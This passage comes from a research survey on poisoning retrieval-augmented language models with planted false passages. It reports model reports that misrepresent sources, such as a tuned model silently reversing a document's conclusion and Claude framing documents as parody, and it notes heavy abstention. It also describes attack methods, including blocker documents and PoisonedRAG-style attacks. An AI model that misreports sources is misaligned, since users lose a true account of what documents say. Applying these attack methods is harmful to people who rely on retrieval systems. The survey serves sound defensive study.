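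The benchmark has 317 questions, for which Ahmed and colleagues took both the old and the current answer from official sources. Their main measure is in effect the parametric override rate. These are the rates when the prompt told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
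| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |

Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5, which Ahmed and colleagues could test only through its replies, lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

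They examined the two smaller models with the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into logits as if that layer were the last. They measured how far the document lowered the current answer's score relative to the outdated one's. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average drop was 0.008 in the first half of the layers and 1.380 in the second half. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 0.169 and 1.897. This fits the earlier finding that conflicts take place in later layers, although Ortu and colleagues caution that the logit lens can be misleading in early ones.

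A bigger late shift might be expected to go with more changed answers. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on medical questions by strengthening the instruction while keeping the outdated claim the same:

| Prompt | Llama: answers overridden | Llama: late shift | Qwen: answers overridden | Qwen: late shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral label | 30.2% | 1.815 | 36.0% | 1.214 |
| Labelled "most current" | 34.0% | 1.755 | 60.0% | 1.256 |
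| Same label, told to consider it | 45.3% | 1.783 | 68.0% | 1.335 |
| Same label, told to follow it | 66.0% | 1.848 | 76.0% | 1.406 |

From the first row to the last, the override rate more than doubled in both models, while the shift grew by 2% in Llama and 16% in Qwen. A regression that compared each question with itself under the four prompts gave a similar result. The strongest instruction multiplied the odds of an override by 4.63 in Llama and 4.98 in Qwen. An increase of one standard deviation in the shift multiplied the odds by 0.94 in Llama (95% interval 0.73 to 1.21) and 1.11 in Qwen (0.85 to 1.47).

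The size of the shift therefore poorly predicts whether the model will change its answer. The evidence for this is stronger for Llama than for Qwen, whose shift did rise with every step, and neither model's interval rules out a modest link between shift size and answer changes. The instruction may act through a part of the computation that this measure doesn't capture.

Directly changing the late state didn't help much either. For questions where the document had overridden a correct answer, Ahmed and colleagues used activation patching to replace the state of the last prompt token with the state from a run without the document. The current answer became the more likely one in only 1 of 39 cases for Qwen and 2 of 37 for Llama. The patch moved Qwen's margin between the two answers by 0.307 on average, but a late-layer patch from an unrelated question moved it by 0.260, so most of the effect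 had nothing to do with the particular fact.

They also tried adding a vector meant to steer Qwen towards current answers. It corrected at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than random vectors of the same size.

These failures don't show that the stored answer was gone, because the document stayed in the prompt and attention heads could still copy from it as the model wrote each later word. JuICE changed particular heads and restored short answers, which is easier than restoring the content of a multi-sentence reply.

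### Dates and detectors

Patching worked far better in a second experiment, which used the larger Qwen and Llama models. Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. When the prompt gave only dates, the models seldom switched from the old answer to the current one. When it also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B made all 50 required switches and Llama-3.1-70B made 47 or 50, depending on the format.

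They then swapped the internal state at the answering date between paired prompts. This moved the preference between two answer options by 23.08 logits in Qwen and 7.82 in Llama, nearly all of the effect of changing the date. The same swap at the document's own date moved it by at most 0.04. These figures come from 20 questions per model, which they had selected because the date changed the model's preference.

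The attention heads that carried this effect also helped with ordinary comparisons. One group of heads in Llama accounted for 39% of the answering date's effect, 36% of the effect in a plain date comparison and 35% in a comparison of numbers. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that a head can be important to a conflict without being dedicated to it.

Researchers have also tried to detect poisoned replies from a model's internal states. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the state of the last prompt token across all layers. On Natural Questions, the classifier caught 98% to 99% of planted answers in five open models and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones.

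The classifier's training examples paired correct replies with accurate passages and planted answers with planted passages. The classifier could therefore be detecting that the prompt contains a planted passage, regardless of whether the model uses it. To learn why some planted passages fail, researchers would also need examples in which the planted passage is present and the model still answers correctly.

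### Limits on comparing families

The internal evidence covers only open-weight models. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run these experiments on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so explaining Claude's resistance by memory heads is a guess. Even within a family, researchers have to search each model separately. Yu and colleagues found their memory head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B and in layer 17 of Pythia-2.8B.

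Internal measurements are also hard to compare between families. The late shift was larger in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B under every prompt, yet Llama kept more of its correct answers. Logit scales differ between models, so the larger shift doesn't mean that the documents influenced Llama more.

Ahmed and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in an exploratory analysis. When they kept only the 36 questions that passed the closed-book check in every arm of the comparison, the difference between the two Qwen versions was no longer significant (override rates of 0.56 and 0.47), and the difference between the Llama versions reversed direction (0.61 and 0.39). Because the result depended heavily on the choice of questions, they draw no conclusion about whether post-training causes the vulnerability.

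### Bringing the planted answer back

Someone with access to a model's weights can test why it ignored a planted passage by trying to make it give the planted answer. The test starts with questions the model answers correctly both closed-book and with the planted passage present. For each question, the margin is the planted answer's logit minus the stored answer's, so it is negative when the model favors the stored answer.

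The tester then finds a second prompt, with the same passage, under which the model adopts the planted answer, perhaps by telling it to use only the document. Copying the output of one head or layer from this run into the original run shows how much that component matters:

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{ignored}}}{m_{\text{adopted}}-m_{\text{ignored}}}$$

Suppose the margin is −3 in the original run and +2 in the second. If a patch raises the original margin to +0.5, $R$ is 0.7 and the planted answer now leads. If repeating the patch with the output from an unrelated question gives an $R$ of 0.6, only 0.1 of the recovery is specific to this conflict. As a check on the code, copying a run's own output back into it should change nothing.

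Scaling the outputs of attention heads doesn't require a second prompt. The tester weakens the heads that appear to support the stored answer, for example by multiplying their outputs by 0.5 and then by 0, and repeats this on the same number of random heads in the same layers. If the model gives the planted answer only when the chosen heads are weakened, recall from memory was probably suppressing it. If the model gives it only after the tester strengthens heads that copy from the passage, the planted answer was probably reaching the last token too weakly.

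The tester should use half of the questions to choose the attention heads and the other half to test them. Both steps should include single false sentences and coherent passages, because a head can play a different role with each kind of text. The tester should also check full replies as well as margins, since a changed first word may not change the answer. Closed-book accuracy should stay about the same. If it drops, the planted answer may have returned only because the tester damaged the model's memory.

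## How training changes reliance on retrieved text

Removing heads or patching states can show which parts of a finished model favour the stored answer, but not why training made them do so. To study that, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Some developers of open models publish their checkpoints, so anyone can run the same conflict test on each one and see when the model becomes more or less likely to adopt the passage's answer.

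### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It gets no explicit instruction on whether to rely on its memory or on the text in its prompt, so any preference has to come from patterns in the data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, tested which patterns matter by training a small eight-layer model from scratch on short biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. They then asked the model about these people without a passage, about new people with a biography in the prompt, and about the original people with an altered biography in the prompt.

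When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use a passage it was given. When documents described each person twice in different words, the model learned both skills, because it could copy details in the second description from the first. This second model consistently followed the altered biographies, even for facts it had memorised with high confidence.

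This changed when Kim and colleagues altered 1% of the details in the first description and left the second unchanged. The model still followed passages early in training, but gradually came to rely more on its memory. Copying from the first description gave the right detail only 99% of the time, so memory became more reliable once the model's recall was more than 99% accurate. The model also got worse at using passages about people it had never seen, and by the end of training it answered only 31.5% of questions about them correctly.

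That side effect shrank when some people appeared far more often than others, as they do in real text. In this version, the most common person appeared 1,000 times as often as the thousandth most common. The table shows how often the model, at the end of training, correctly used a passage about a new person.

| Altered details | Everyone equally common | A few common, most rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
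| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With uneven frequencies and 1% error, the model came to favor its memory for the most common 5% of people and the passage for the rarest 5%. This resembles the popularity gradient that Jeripity Venkata measured in commercial models, so ordinary web text may be enough to produce it. With uneven frequencies but no errors, the model mostly followed the passage, however confident its memory was.

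An eight-layer model trained on invented biographies is very different from a commercial one, but Kim and colleagues found the same sequence in the public checkpoints of Pythia, which followed the prompt early in pretraining and relied more on memory later. Among Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, larger models relied more on memory by the end of pretraining, which fits the link between size and memory use that Fouilhé and colleagues found.

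The length of text that a model sees at once in training may matter too. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, pretrained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the length of this window. Scores on closed-book questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Their explanation is that a model has less need to store information that it can find in the window. They put it as an inequality:

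$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho)\le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)\quad\text{for } m>k$$

$\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ is the least information about the task that the weights must store to keep the average error at or below $\rho$ with a window of length $k$. The inequality proves only that a model with a longer window *can* meet the same error limit while storing less. Uzunoglu and colleagues didn't give these pretrained models false passages, so it is a guess that long windows make planted answers easier to adopt.

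### Instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers tune the model on requests paired with good replies. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this tuning increases a model's reliance on its documents only at first, even though many of the requests come with a text to use.

Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, and tested the models repeatedly during tuning. The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about fictional world events, and requests to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. With Llama-2-7B on TULU, average reliance on the prompt rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the world-events questions, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving after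 reliance had started to drop, and the peak often came well before the model had finished one pass through the tuning data. All three models showed the same rise and fall on all three datasets.

They then changed the tuning data to find the cause, mostly with Llama-2-7B:

| Tuning data | After the early rise, reliance on the prompt |
|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | Falls |
| Alpaca without examples naming countries or capitals | Falls |
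| Only the Alpaca examples that come with a text (about 30%) | Falls |
| Alpaca without the 25% of examples most predictable without their text | Barely falls |

The second row was tested on false capitals, so the model was probably not just memorising the facts in the test. The last row points to examples in which the text repeats what the model already knows. If a prompt asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and includes an account of his career, the model can learn to answer correctly without using the account.

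Goyal and colleagues explain the timing by which examples have the most influence at each point. At first, the model does badly on examples that can't be answered without the text, and correcting those errors increases its attention to the text. Once it handles them well, most of the remaining improvement comes from the redundant examples, where recalling the answer also works. Attention then moves back towards the subject of the question. They prove this for a one-layer model, using the share of probability that goes to the text's answer $c$ rather than the memorised answer $a$:

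$$M^{(t)}=\frac{P_t(c)}{P_t(c)+P_t(a)},\qquad M^{(1)}>M^{(0)},\quad M^{(1)}>M^{(2)}$$

The proof says that $M$ peaks in the middle. It doesn't say whether the model ends up above or below where it started, and that helps to reconcile this study with one that seems to contradict it. Kim and colleagues compared two base models with versions tuned on TULU:

| Model | Memorised answer, before | Prompt's answer, before | Memorised answer, after | Prompt's answer, after |
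|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% | 5.3% | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 71.6% |

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss any peak between them. Llama-2-7B also ended slightly above its starting point in Goyal and colleagues' tests. But the rise in Kim and colleagues' results is much larger, and they used different prompts, so the timing of the tests may not fully explain why the results differ. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen3 rely less on memory and Ministral-3 rely more on it, so tuned models don't always adopt more planted answers than base models do.

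Tuning can also change where in a conversation a false paragraph is most likely to affect a model's answer. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, put a false paragraph in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message from the assistant. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly closed-book. Four base models all gave the planted answer most often when the paragraph came from the assistant. After tuning, all of them except Qwen2.5-7B gave the planted answer most often when the paragraph was in a separate user message. These results show a change in which placement ranked highest, not that tuning made the models give the planted answer more often overall.

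Putting retrieved passages in a separate message, rather than using a single message, raised adoption by 5 to 8 points for most tuned models and by an average of 22 points for Mistral-7B. An operator who makes this switch could therefore see adoption change even if the model stays the same.

A tuned model may also ignore a planted passage because it reads less well. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, report that tuning can weaken a model's ability to find and use information in the text supplied by the user. In the 2024 preprint, they found that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on earlier text in the conversation, and suggested that models learn from this to give the user's tokens less weight. Marking the examples that did depend on earlier text improved performance on tasks that require it. If a model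 ignored a planted passage because it reads poorly, it should also miss answers in true passages.

### Preference tuning

Many developers next show the model pairs of replies and train it towards the better one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

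Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly changes in the ratios affect the loss. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss does not depend on which reply is true, so the choice of pairs determines whether the model learns to follow a document or override it.

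Zahraei and colleagues measured the effect of this stage on their summarising task, in which a model reports claims less faithfully when it disagrees with them than when it agrees. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

A final stage of reinforcement learning reportedly repaired part of the damage. The finished Tulu-3 8B improved slightly, to 23.2 points, but the 70B model stayed at 31.4.

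The kind of error also changed. On documents with unsafe or socially biased claims, the 70B model reversed the source's conclusion without saying so in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after. Such a model could look resistant to a planted passage while giving the user a false account of what the passage says. An operator would have trouble detecting the attack from the replies, because they wouldn't show that a document contained the false claim.

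Zahraei and colleagues suspect that preference data often marks a faithful summary of a harmful document as the rejected reply. That can't be the whole cause, since in a separate training run without safety data, instruction tuning still produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added another 11.5. These results suggest that preference tuning can make a model override a source, but they come from summaries, so they don't show how often this happens when a model answers questions such as who runs OpenAI.

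### Training to follow documents or to doubt them

Some researchers treat ignoring a retrieved document as a fault and train models to correct it. *Context-DPO* (2024) builds preference pairs from passages containing false facts. The preferred reply gives the passage's false answer, with reasoning based on the passage, and the rejected reply gives the true one. If a passage said that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, the training would make "Tim Cook" more likely and "Sam Altman" less likely. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) added similar data to its training for the same purpose. This training makes sense if the operator controls the documents and they are newer than the model's memory, but if an attacker has poisoned the collection, it rewards the reply the attacker wants.

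A model can learn to depend on documents without seeing any false ones in training. Uzunoglu and colleagues tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were from the question's field. With more relevant documents in training, the models scored higher when the test documents supported the right answer, but lower when the documents were misleading or absent. The number of documents never changed, so their relevance must have caused the difference. A company that tunes a model on its clean archive could therefore make the model easier to poison with planted passages.

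When Goyal and colleagues enlarged the Alpaca training set by 10% with examples containing altered facts, the model followed altered biographies more often but altered quotations no more than before. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%. They suggest that the added examples discouraged replies that agree with known facts.

Knowledgeable-R1, a method from *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), instead trains models to resist misleading retrieved text by relying on their own knowledge. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely. Ordinarily, every answer is sampled from a prompt that includes the retrieved passage. If the passage is false and all the answers repeat it, none is better than the others, so the model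 learns nothing from that question.

Knowledgeable-R1 also samples answers without the passage. It then asks how likely the model would have been to give those answers with the passage present, and compares both groups in a single pool. An answer with reward $R$ gets the score

$$A=\frac{R-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose the model gives four answers with the false passage, all "Tim Cook", and four without it, three of them the correct "Sam Altman". Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each "Sam Altman" then has a normalized score of about +1.3, and each wrong answer about −0.8. Training makes "Sam Altman" more likely in the prompt that contains the false passage. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory when answers from the passage have higher rewards overall, so that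 the model doesn't stop using its memory early in training.

The training data had equal numbers of true and false passages. The next table shows accuracy when the passage is false, on questions the original model could answer without a passage.

| Model and questions | No extra training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one step | 28.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
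| Qwen2.5-7B, several steps | 32.5% | 57.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several false facts | 19.8% | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one step | 48.5% | 70.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several steps | 52.2% | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several false facts | 37.5% | 71.4% | 75.6% |

The study's headline gain of 22.9 points over ordinary reinforcement learning is the average for Qwen. Llama's average gain is about 10 points. On one-step questions, which most resemble those in PoisonedRAG, nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the mixed passages. Plain supervised tuning on the same mix also helped. Across all one-step questions, including those the model couldn't answer closed-book, it raised accuracy with false passages from 11.3% to 22.0% for Qwen and from 24.9% to 35.9% for Llama.

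When the passages were true, Knowledgeable-R1 improved both models compared with no extra training, but it scored 2 to 4 points below ordinary reinforcement learning in four of six comparisons. The study reports that its method was best for both models when passages contradicted each other, but its results table shows Llama scoring 73.7% with that method and 76.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

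These scores count correct answers, so they don't distinguish planted answers from other mistakes. The false passages in training and testing also came from the same benchmark, and an attacker's passages might look different. The researchers didn't test how well the method works when the number of false passages among the five changes. They found that it beat ordinary reinforcement learning on false passages even when 99% of the training passages were true, a proportion that is probably closer to that of a real collection.

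With little extra training, developers may be able to adjust how much a model relies on retrieved text instead of its memory. Kim and colleagues started with a model that had been pretrained on consistent biographies and almost always followed the passage. They trained it for 500 more steps on documents about 1,000 people, with some details altered. The model then began to rely on memorized answers over the passage when its confidence in them was high, and this tendency was stronger when the documents contained more errors. The researchers suggest training with more errors for systems that search the open web, and with fewer for those that search curated legal or medical databases. So far, the evidence for this adjustment comes only from their small model.

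### Training to ignore commands

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model that obeys any text in its prompt to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposes that models likewise follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the training used three levels of privilege and artificial conflicts between them. The 2024 study applied it to GPT-3.5 through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 2026 study extends the idea to five levels and uses a version of direct preference optimization that gives more weight to more serious violations.

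The StruQ and SecAlign methods separate the user's request from the accompanying data. StruQ tunes a model on examples whose data contains a planted command and whose target reply answers only the user's request. SecAlign uses the same kind of example in preference pairs, where the rejected reply obeys the planted command. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, cut the share of successful attacks on two Llama models by more than half in INFUSE.

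All of these methods train the model on commands it should not obey. The planted sentence "Tim Cook has run OpenAI since 2024" contains no command, so it creates no conflict between instructions. If the operator has told the model to answer from the documents, a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would give the planted answer. This may partly explain why the Claude model in Watson and colleagues' tests ignored the planted commands but still made many of the false changes.

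Models need dedicated training examples to resist false statements. *Beyond Belief* (2026) used 249 short conversations in which a user made a request based on false information, such as to pay someone or submit a form, and the target reply declined without acting. Each was paired with a genuine request, for which the target was to carry it out. The genuine requests were needed to keep the model useful, but training on them alone made it more likely to act than it was before training. Developers who train agents only on successful tasks could therefore weaken the agents' resistance to false statements, even if the data contains no attacks.

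### Reasoning models

Developers also train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This can expose a contradiction between a passage and what the model learned in training, but the model may still follow either source. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the justifications they gave users. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned a conflict with the document much more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Gemini and Qwen models in particular sometimes noted the conflict but still gave the document's answer. The most common failure, however, was to follow the document without mentioning any conflict.

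Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it had flagged the conflict. Flagging may not have caused this, because a firmly stored answer could make a model more likely both to flag a conflict and to keep its answer.

When Zahraei and colleagues prompted models to reason before summarising, the share of disputed claims reported faithfully fell from 69.6% to 54.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 66.7% to 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its reasoning, Claude often judged whether the source was credible, although the task was only to report it, and some of its summaries then presented the document as a parody or thought experiment. Even when Claude agreed with the claim, only 42.4% of its summaries were faithful. Reasoning made Claude more suspicious of documents in general, so an operator would lose true information as well as false.

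Lai and Huang's verification prompt told models to check a passage and then rely on it. False answers rose most in the reasoning model o4-mini, and they rose both on questions it could answer without the passage and on questions it couldn't. In DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini, false answers rose mostly on questions the models could answer without the passage, partly because they already adopted most false answers on the others.

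These results suggest that reasoning helps a model apply whatever standard it has been given, whether that is the passage's internal consistency or the model's own knowledge. This reading is only plausible, because o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini differ in more than reasoning, and Zahraei and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the training.

A better comparison would hold the model fixed and change only the reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) moves towards this by testing models that reason only when asked, models with built-in reasoning, and controls within the same model. In its anchor condition, all eight models followed the document 95% to 99% of the time and none kept its own answer. With rates that high, any effect of reasoning would be too small to see. Passages that the model adopts about half the time without reasoning would make a better test, because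 the rate could then rise or fall.

### What outsiders can't check

Testing whether a training stage caused a model to ignore planted passages requires the checkpoints from just before and after that stage. The tester chooses questions that both checkpoints answer correctly without retrieved text, then compares how often each adopts the same planted answer. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned Llama models, the result reversed when they restricted the questions in a similar way. The tester also needs true passages on questions that neither checkpoint can answer alone. If a stage lowers adoption of false answers from 70% to 50% and use of true ones from 95% to 75%, it has probably reduced the model's tendency or ability to use documents of any kind.

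The prompt format matters too, because base models haven't learned chat markup and tuned models are trained to use it. Running the base and tuned checkpoints with and without the markup shows whether the result depends on the format.

Outsiders can't do any of this with GPT, Claude or Gemini models, because their developers don't release the checkpoints or the full training data. They therefore can't test Thornton's claim that Constitutional AI explains Claude's result, or any claim that instruction-hierarchy training explains how well a current GPT model resists planted commands. OpenAI's researchers published the idea of instruction-hierarchy training, but outsiders can't see how much of it a given model received or how the model would have behaved without it. Zahraei and colleagues showed what DPO did to Tulu-3 and OLMo-3. The same cause may explain Claude's unfaithful summaries, but that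 is an analogy with other developers' models.

Outsiders can still test successive versions of a closed model, or one version with reasoning turned on and off if the developer offers that choice. A drop in the adoption of planted passages between two versions is a real difference, but it can't be attributed to any one change because the developer may have changed the pretraining data, model size, tuning and hidden system prompt at once.

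## Comparing model families on planted false facts

Researchers can compare finished models, open or closed, by giving them the same kind of poisoned passages and counting each kind of reply. Four studies from 2026 allow such comparisons, but their rankings often differ. In the study with the fullest breakdown of replies, the models differ mostly in how often they decline to answer.

### Six generators and five attacks

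In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) tested six generators on questions from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. They mainly aimed to trace a wrong answer to the words that caused it, by masking parts of the prompt and rerunning the model. To produce wrong answers, they used five published attacks: two versions of PoisonedRAG (with and without access to the retriever), AbvDecoding, CorpusPoison and GASLITE.

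Every reply was classified as an abstention, the planted answer, or an answer that matched no planted answer in the retrieved passages ("untraceable" in the table). The figures are averages over the five attacks.

| Model | Natural Questions: abstained | Natural Questions: untraceable | Natural Questions: planted | MS-MARCO: abstained | MS-MARCO: untraceable | MS-MARCO: planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
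| Gemma 7B | 0.4% | 9.4% | 90.2% | 1.6% | 36.8% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 10.2% | 89.4% | 2.8% | 41.4% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 5.4% | 37.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% | 6.7% | 71.6% | 13.6% | 35.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.4% | 6.1% | 53.5% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 93.4% | 1.5% | 5.1% |

The four open-weight models usually gave the planted answer, GPT-5-mini hardly ever did, and GPT-4o-mini fell in between. The picture changes if we leave out the abstentions and look only at replies that gave an answer:

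| Model | Natural Questions: planted share of answers | MS-MARCO: planted share of answers | Natural Questions: range across attacks, all replies | MS-MARCO: range across attacks, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 91% | 63% | 86–95% | 51–69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 57% | 82–93% | 52–58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 60% | 72–92% | 50–65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 59% | 40–86% | 42–57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 50% | 48–57% | 32–40% |
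| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 77% | 3–6% | 3–10% |

On Natural Questions, all six models gave the planted answer in 88% to 91% of the replies that contained an answer. The 86-point gap between Gemma 7B and GPT-5-mini therefore comes almost entirely from how often each model abstained. Nothing in these results suggests that GPT-5-mini was better at finding the truth among poisoned passages. But the few questions it chose to answer may have been unusual, so the results don't prove that it would have adopted the planted answer as often as Gemma if it had answered every question.

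The results can't settle that point because they don't count correct answers separately. A correct answer matches no planted one, so it presumably counts as untraceable. More than a third of the replies on MS-MARCO were untraceable for every model except GPT-5-mini. Cui and Liu call this outcome "confusion" and suggest that noisier retrieval caused it. But many of these replies could have been correct, since a prompt with more clean passages gives a model more chances to find the right answer.

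Cui and Liu also conclude that the model and the dataset mattered more than the attack. That holds for most of the models, but not Qwen2.5. On Natural Questions, it gave the planted answer 86% of the time under GASLITE and 40% under AbvDecoding, where it abstained on more than half of the questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the planted answer 57% of the time under AbvDecoding, so a test using only that attack would have ranked Qwen2.5 as more resistant.

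The number of replies probably also differed between models. The rates come in steps of 0.002 for the OpenAI models, 0.005 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and 0.01 for the two Gemma models, which would fit 500, 200 and 100 replies per attack. If so, the 77% figure for GPT-5-mini on MS-MARCO is based on about 165 answers.

### Abstention as resistance

A model that responds "I don't know" when a planted passage names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI has kept a false answer from the user. It has also withheld the true one, which it may well have stored. Whether that is a good result depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a planted answer $-c$, the average value of a reply is

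$$V = P(\text{correct}) - c\,P(\text{planted})$$

Suppose one model answers 50% of the attacked questions correctly and gives the planted answer to 40%, while a more cautious one answers 10% correctly and gives the planted answer to 5%. Their values are equal when $c$ is about 1.14. The cautious model is better if a false answer does more harm than that, as it surely would in a question about a drug dose. If users can easily check the answers, the first model may be more useful.

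Abstention also helps an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering. Cui and Liu cite earlier work in which a single planted "blocker" document made systems refuse to answer targeted questions. If only planted answers count as successes, such an attack would count as a failure.

Nobody has established why GPT-5-mini abstained so often. Cui and Liu call it "more guarded", which describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it, and they present their interpretations as suggestions, not causal claims. The model may have detected conflicts between the passages, or between the passages and its memory. The prompt may also have made abstaining easy. The cause could also be technical. Reasoning models use part of their output limit before they answer, so a low limit can produce an empty reply, which a scoring program might count as an abstention.

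In Cui and Liu's tests, abstention generally fell as the number of retrieved passages rose, especially on MS-MARCO, so it depended partly on how much evidence the prompt contained. In *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the larger GPT-5 answered 87% to 99% of questions correctly after a filter had removed most of the planted passages, although the prompt allowed it to reply "I don't know". This weakly suggests that GPT-5 models don't abstain by default when they have retrieved text. GPT-5-mini is a different model, though, and only running it on clean passages would show how much of its abstention the planted text caused.

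### GPT-4o and Llama-2-13B without a defence

GuardRAG is a defence that groups similar retrieved passages and removes the most suspicious group before the passages reach the model. To measure its benefit, Jiao and colleagues also ran two models without it. Each prompt held ten passages, three or five of them planted. The planted passages came from the original PoisonedRAG release and were the same for both models. The rates are the percentages of replies that contained the planted or the correct answer, measured on 100 questions per dataset and averaged over three runs.

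| Dataset | Planted passages | GPT-4o: planted | GPT-4o: correct | Llama-2-13B: planted | Llama-2-13B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3 | 32% | 60% | 74% | 26% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 30% | 73% | 77% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 3 | 22% | 78% | 68% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 40% | 63% | 80% | 27% |
| MS-MARCO | 3 | 22% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| MS-MARCO | 5 | 23% | 70% | 87% | 23% |

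The gap between the models is 40 to 64 points, too large to be chance. GPT-4o also resists differently from GPT-5-mini, in that GPT-4o answered at least 60% of the questions correctly instead of abstaining. Smaller differences in the table deserve less weight. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 13 points when planted passages increased from three to five, and it's hard to see why more false text would help.

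GPT-4o's advantage disappeared when Jiao and colleagues tested InstructRAG, a method that has the model write a rationale to separate useful passages from noise. With five planted passages, GPT-4o's rates rose to between 78% and 87% across the three datasets, while Llama-2-13B's rate was 80% on each. Asking for a rationale may have drawn GPT-4o's attention to how well the planted passages supported one another, but Jiao and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

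GPT-4o is also newer than Llama-2-13B. The gap could come from any of the changes in the field between the two releases, so it is weak evidence of a difference between the GPT and Llama families.

The study's comparison of six generators can't fill this gap because the defence was on throughout and removed 87% to 100% of the planted passages. The results therefore mainly measure the filter. They also show how substring matching can mislead. Under an attack called POISONCRAFT on Natural Questions, GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate of the six models, 13%, and also the highest accuracy, 99%. Those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of its replies must have contained both the correct answer and the planted one. Ranking the models by attack success would put GPT-5 last, even though it was the most accurate.

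### When the model has to infer the false answer

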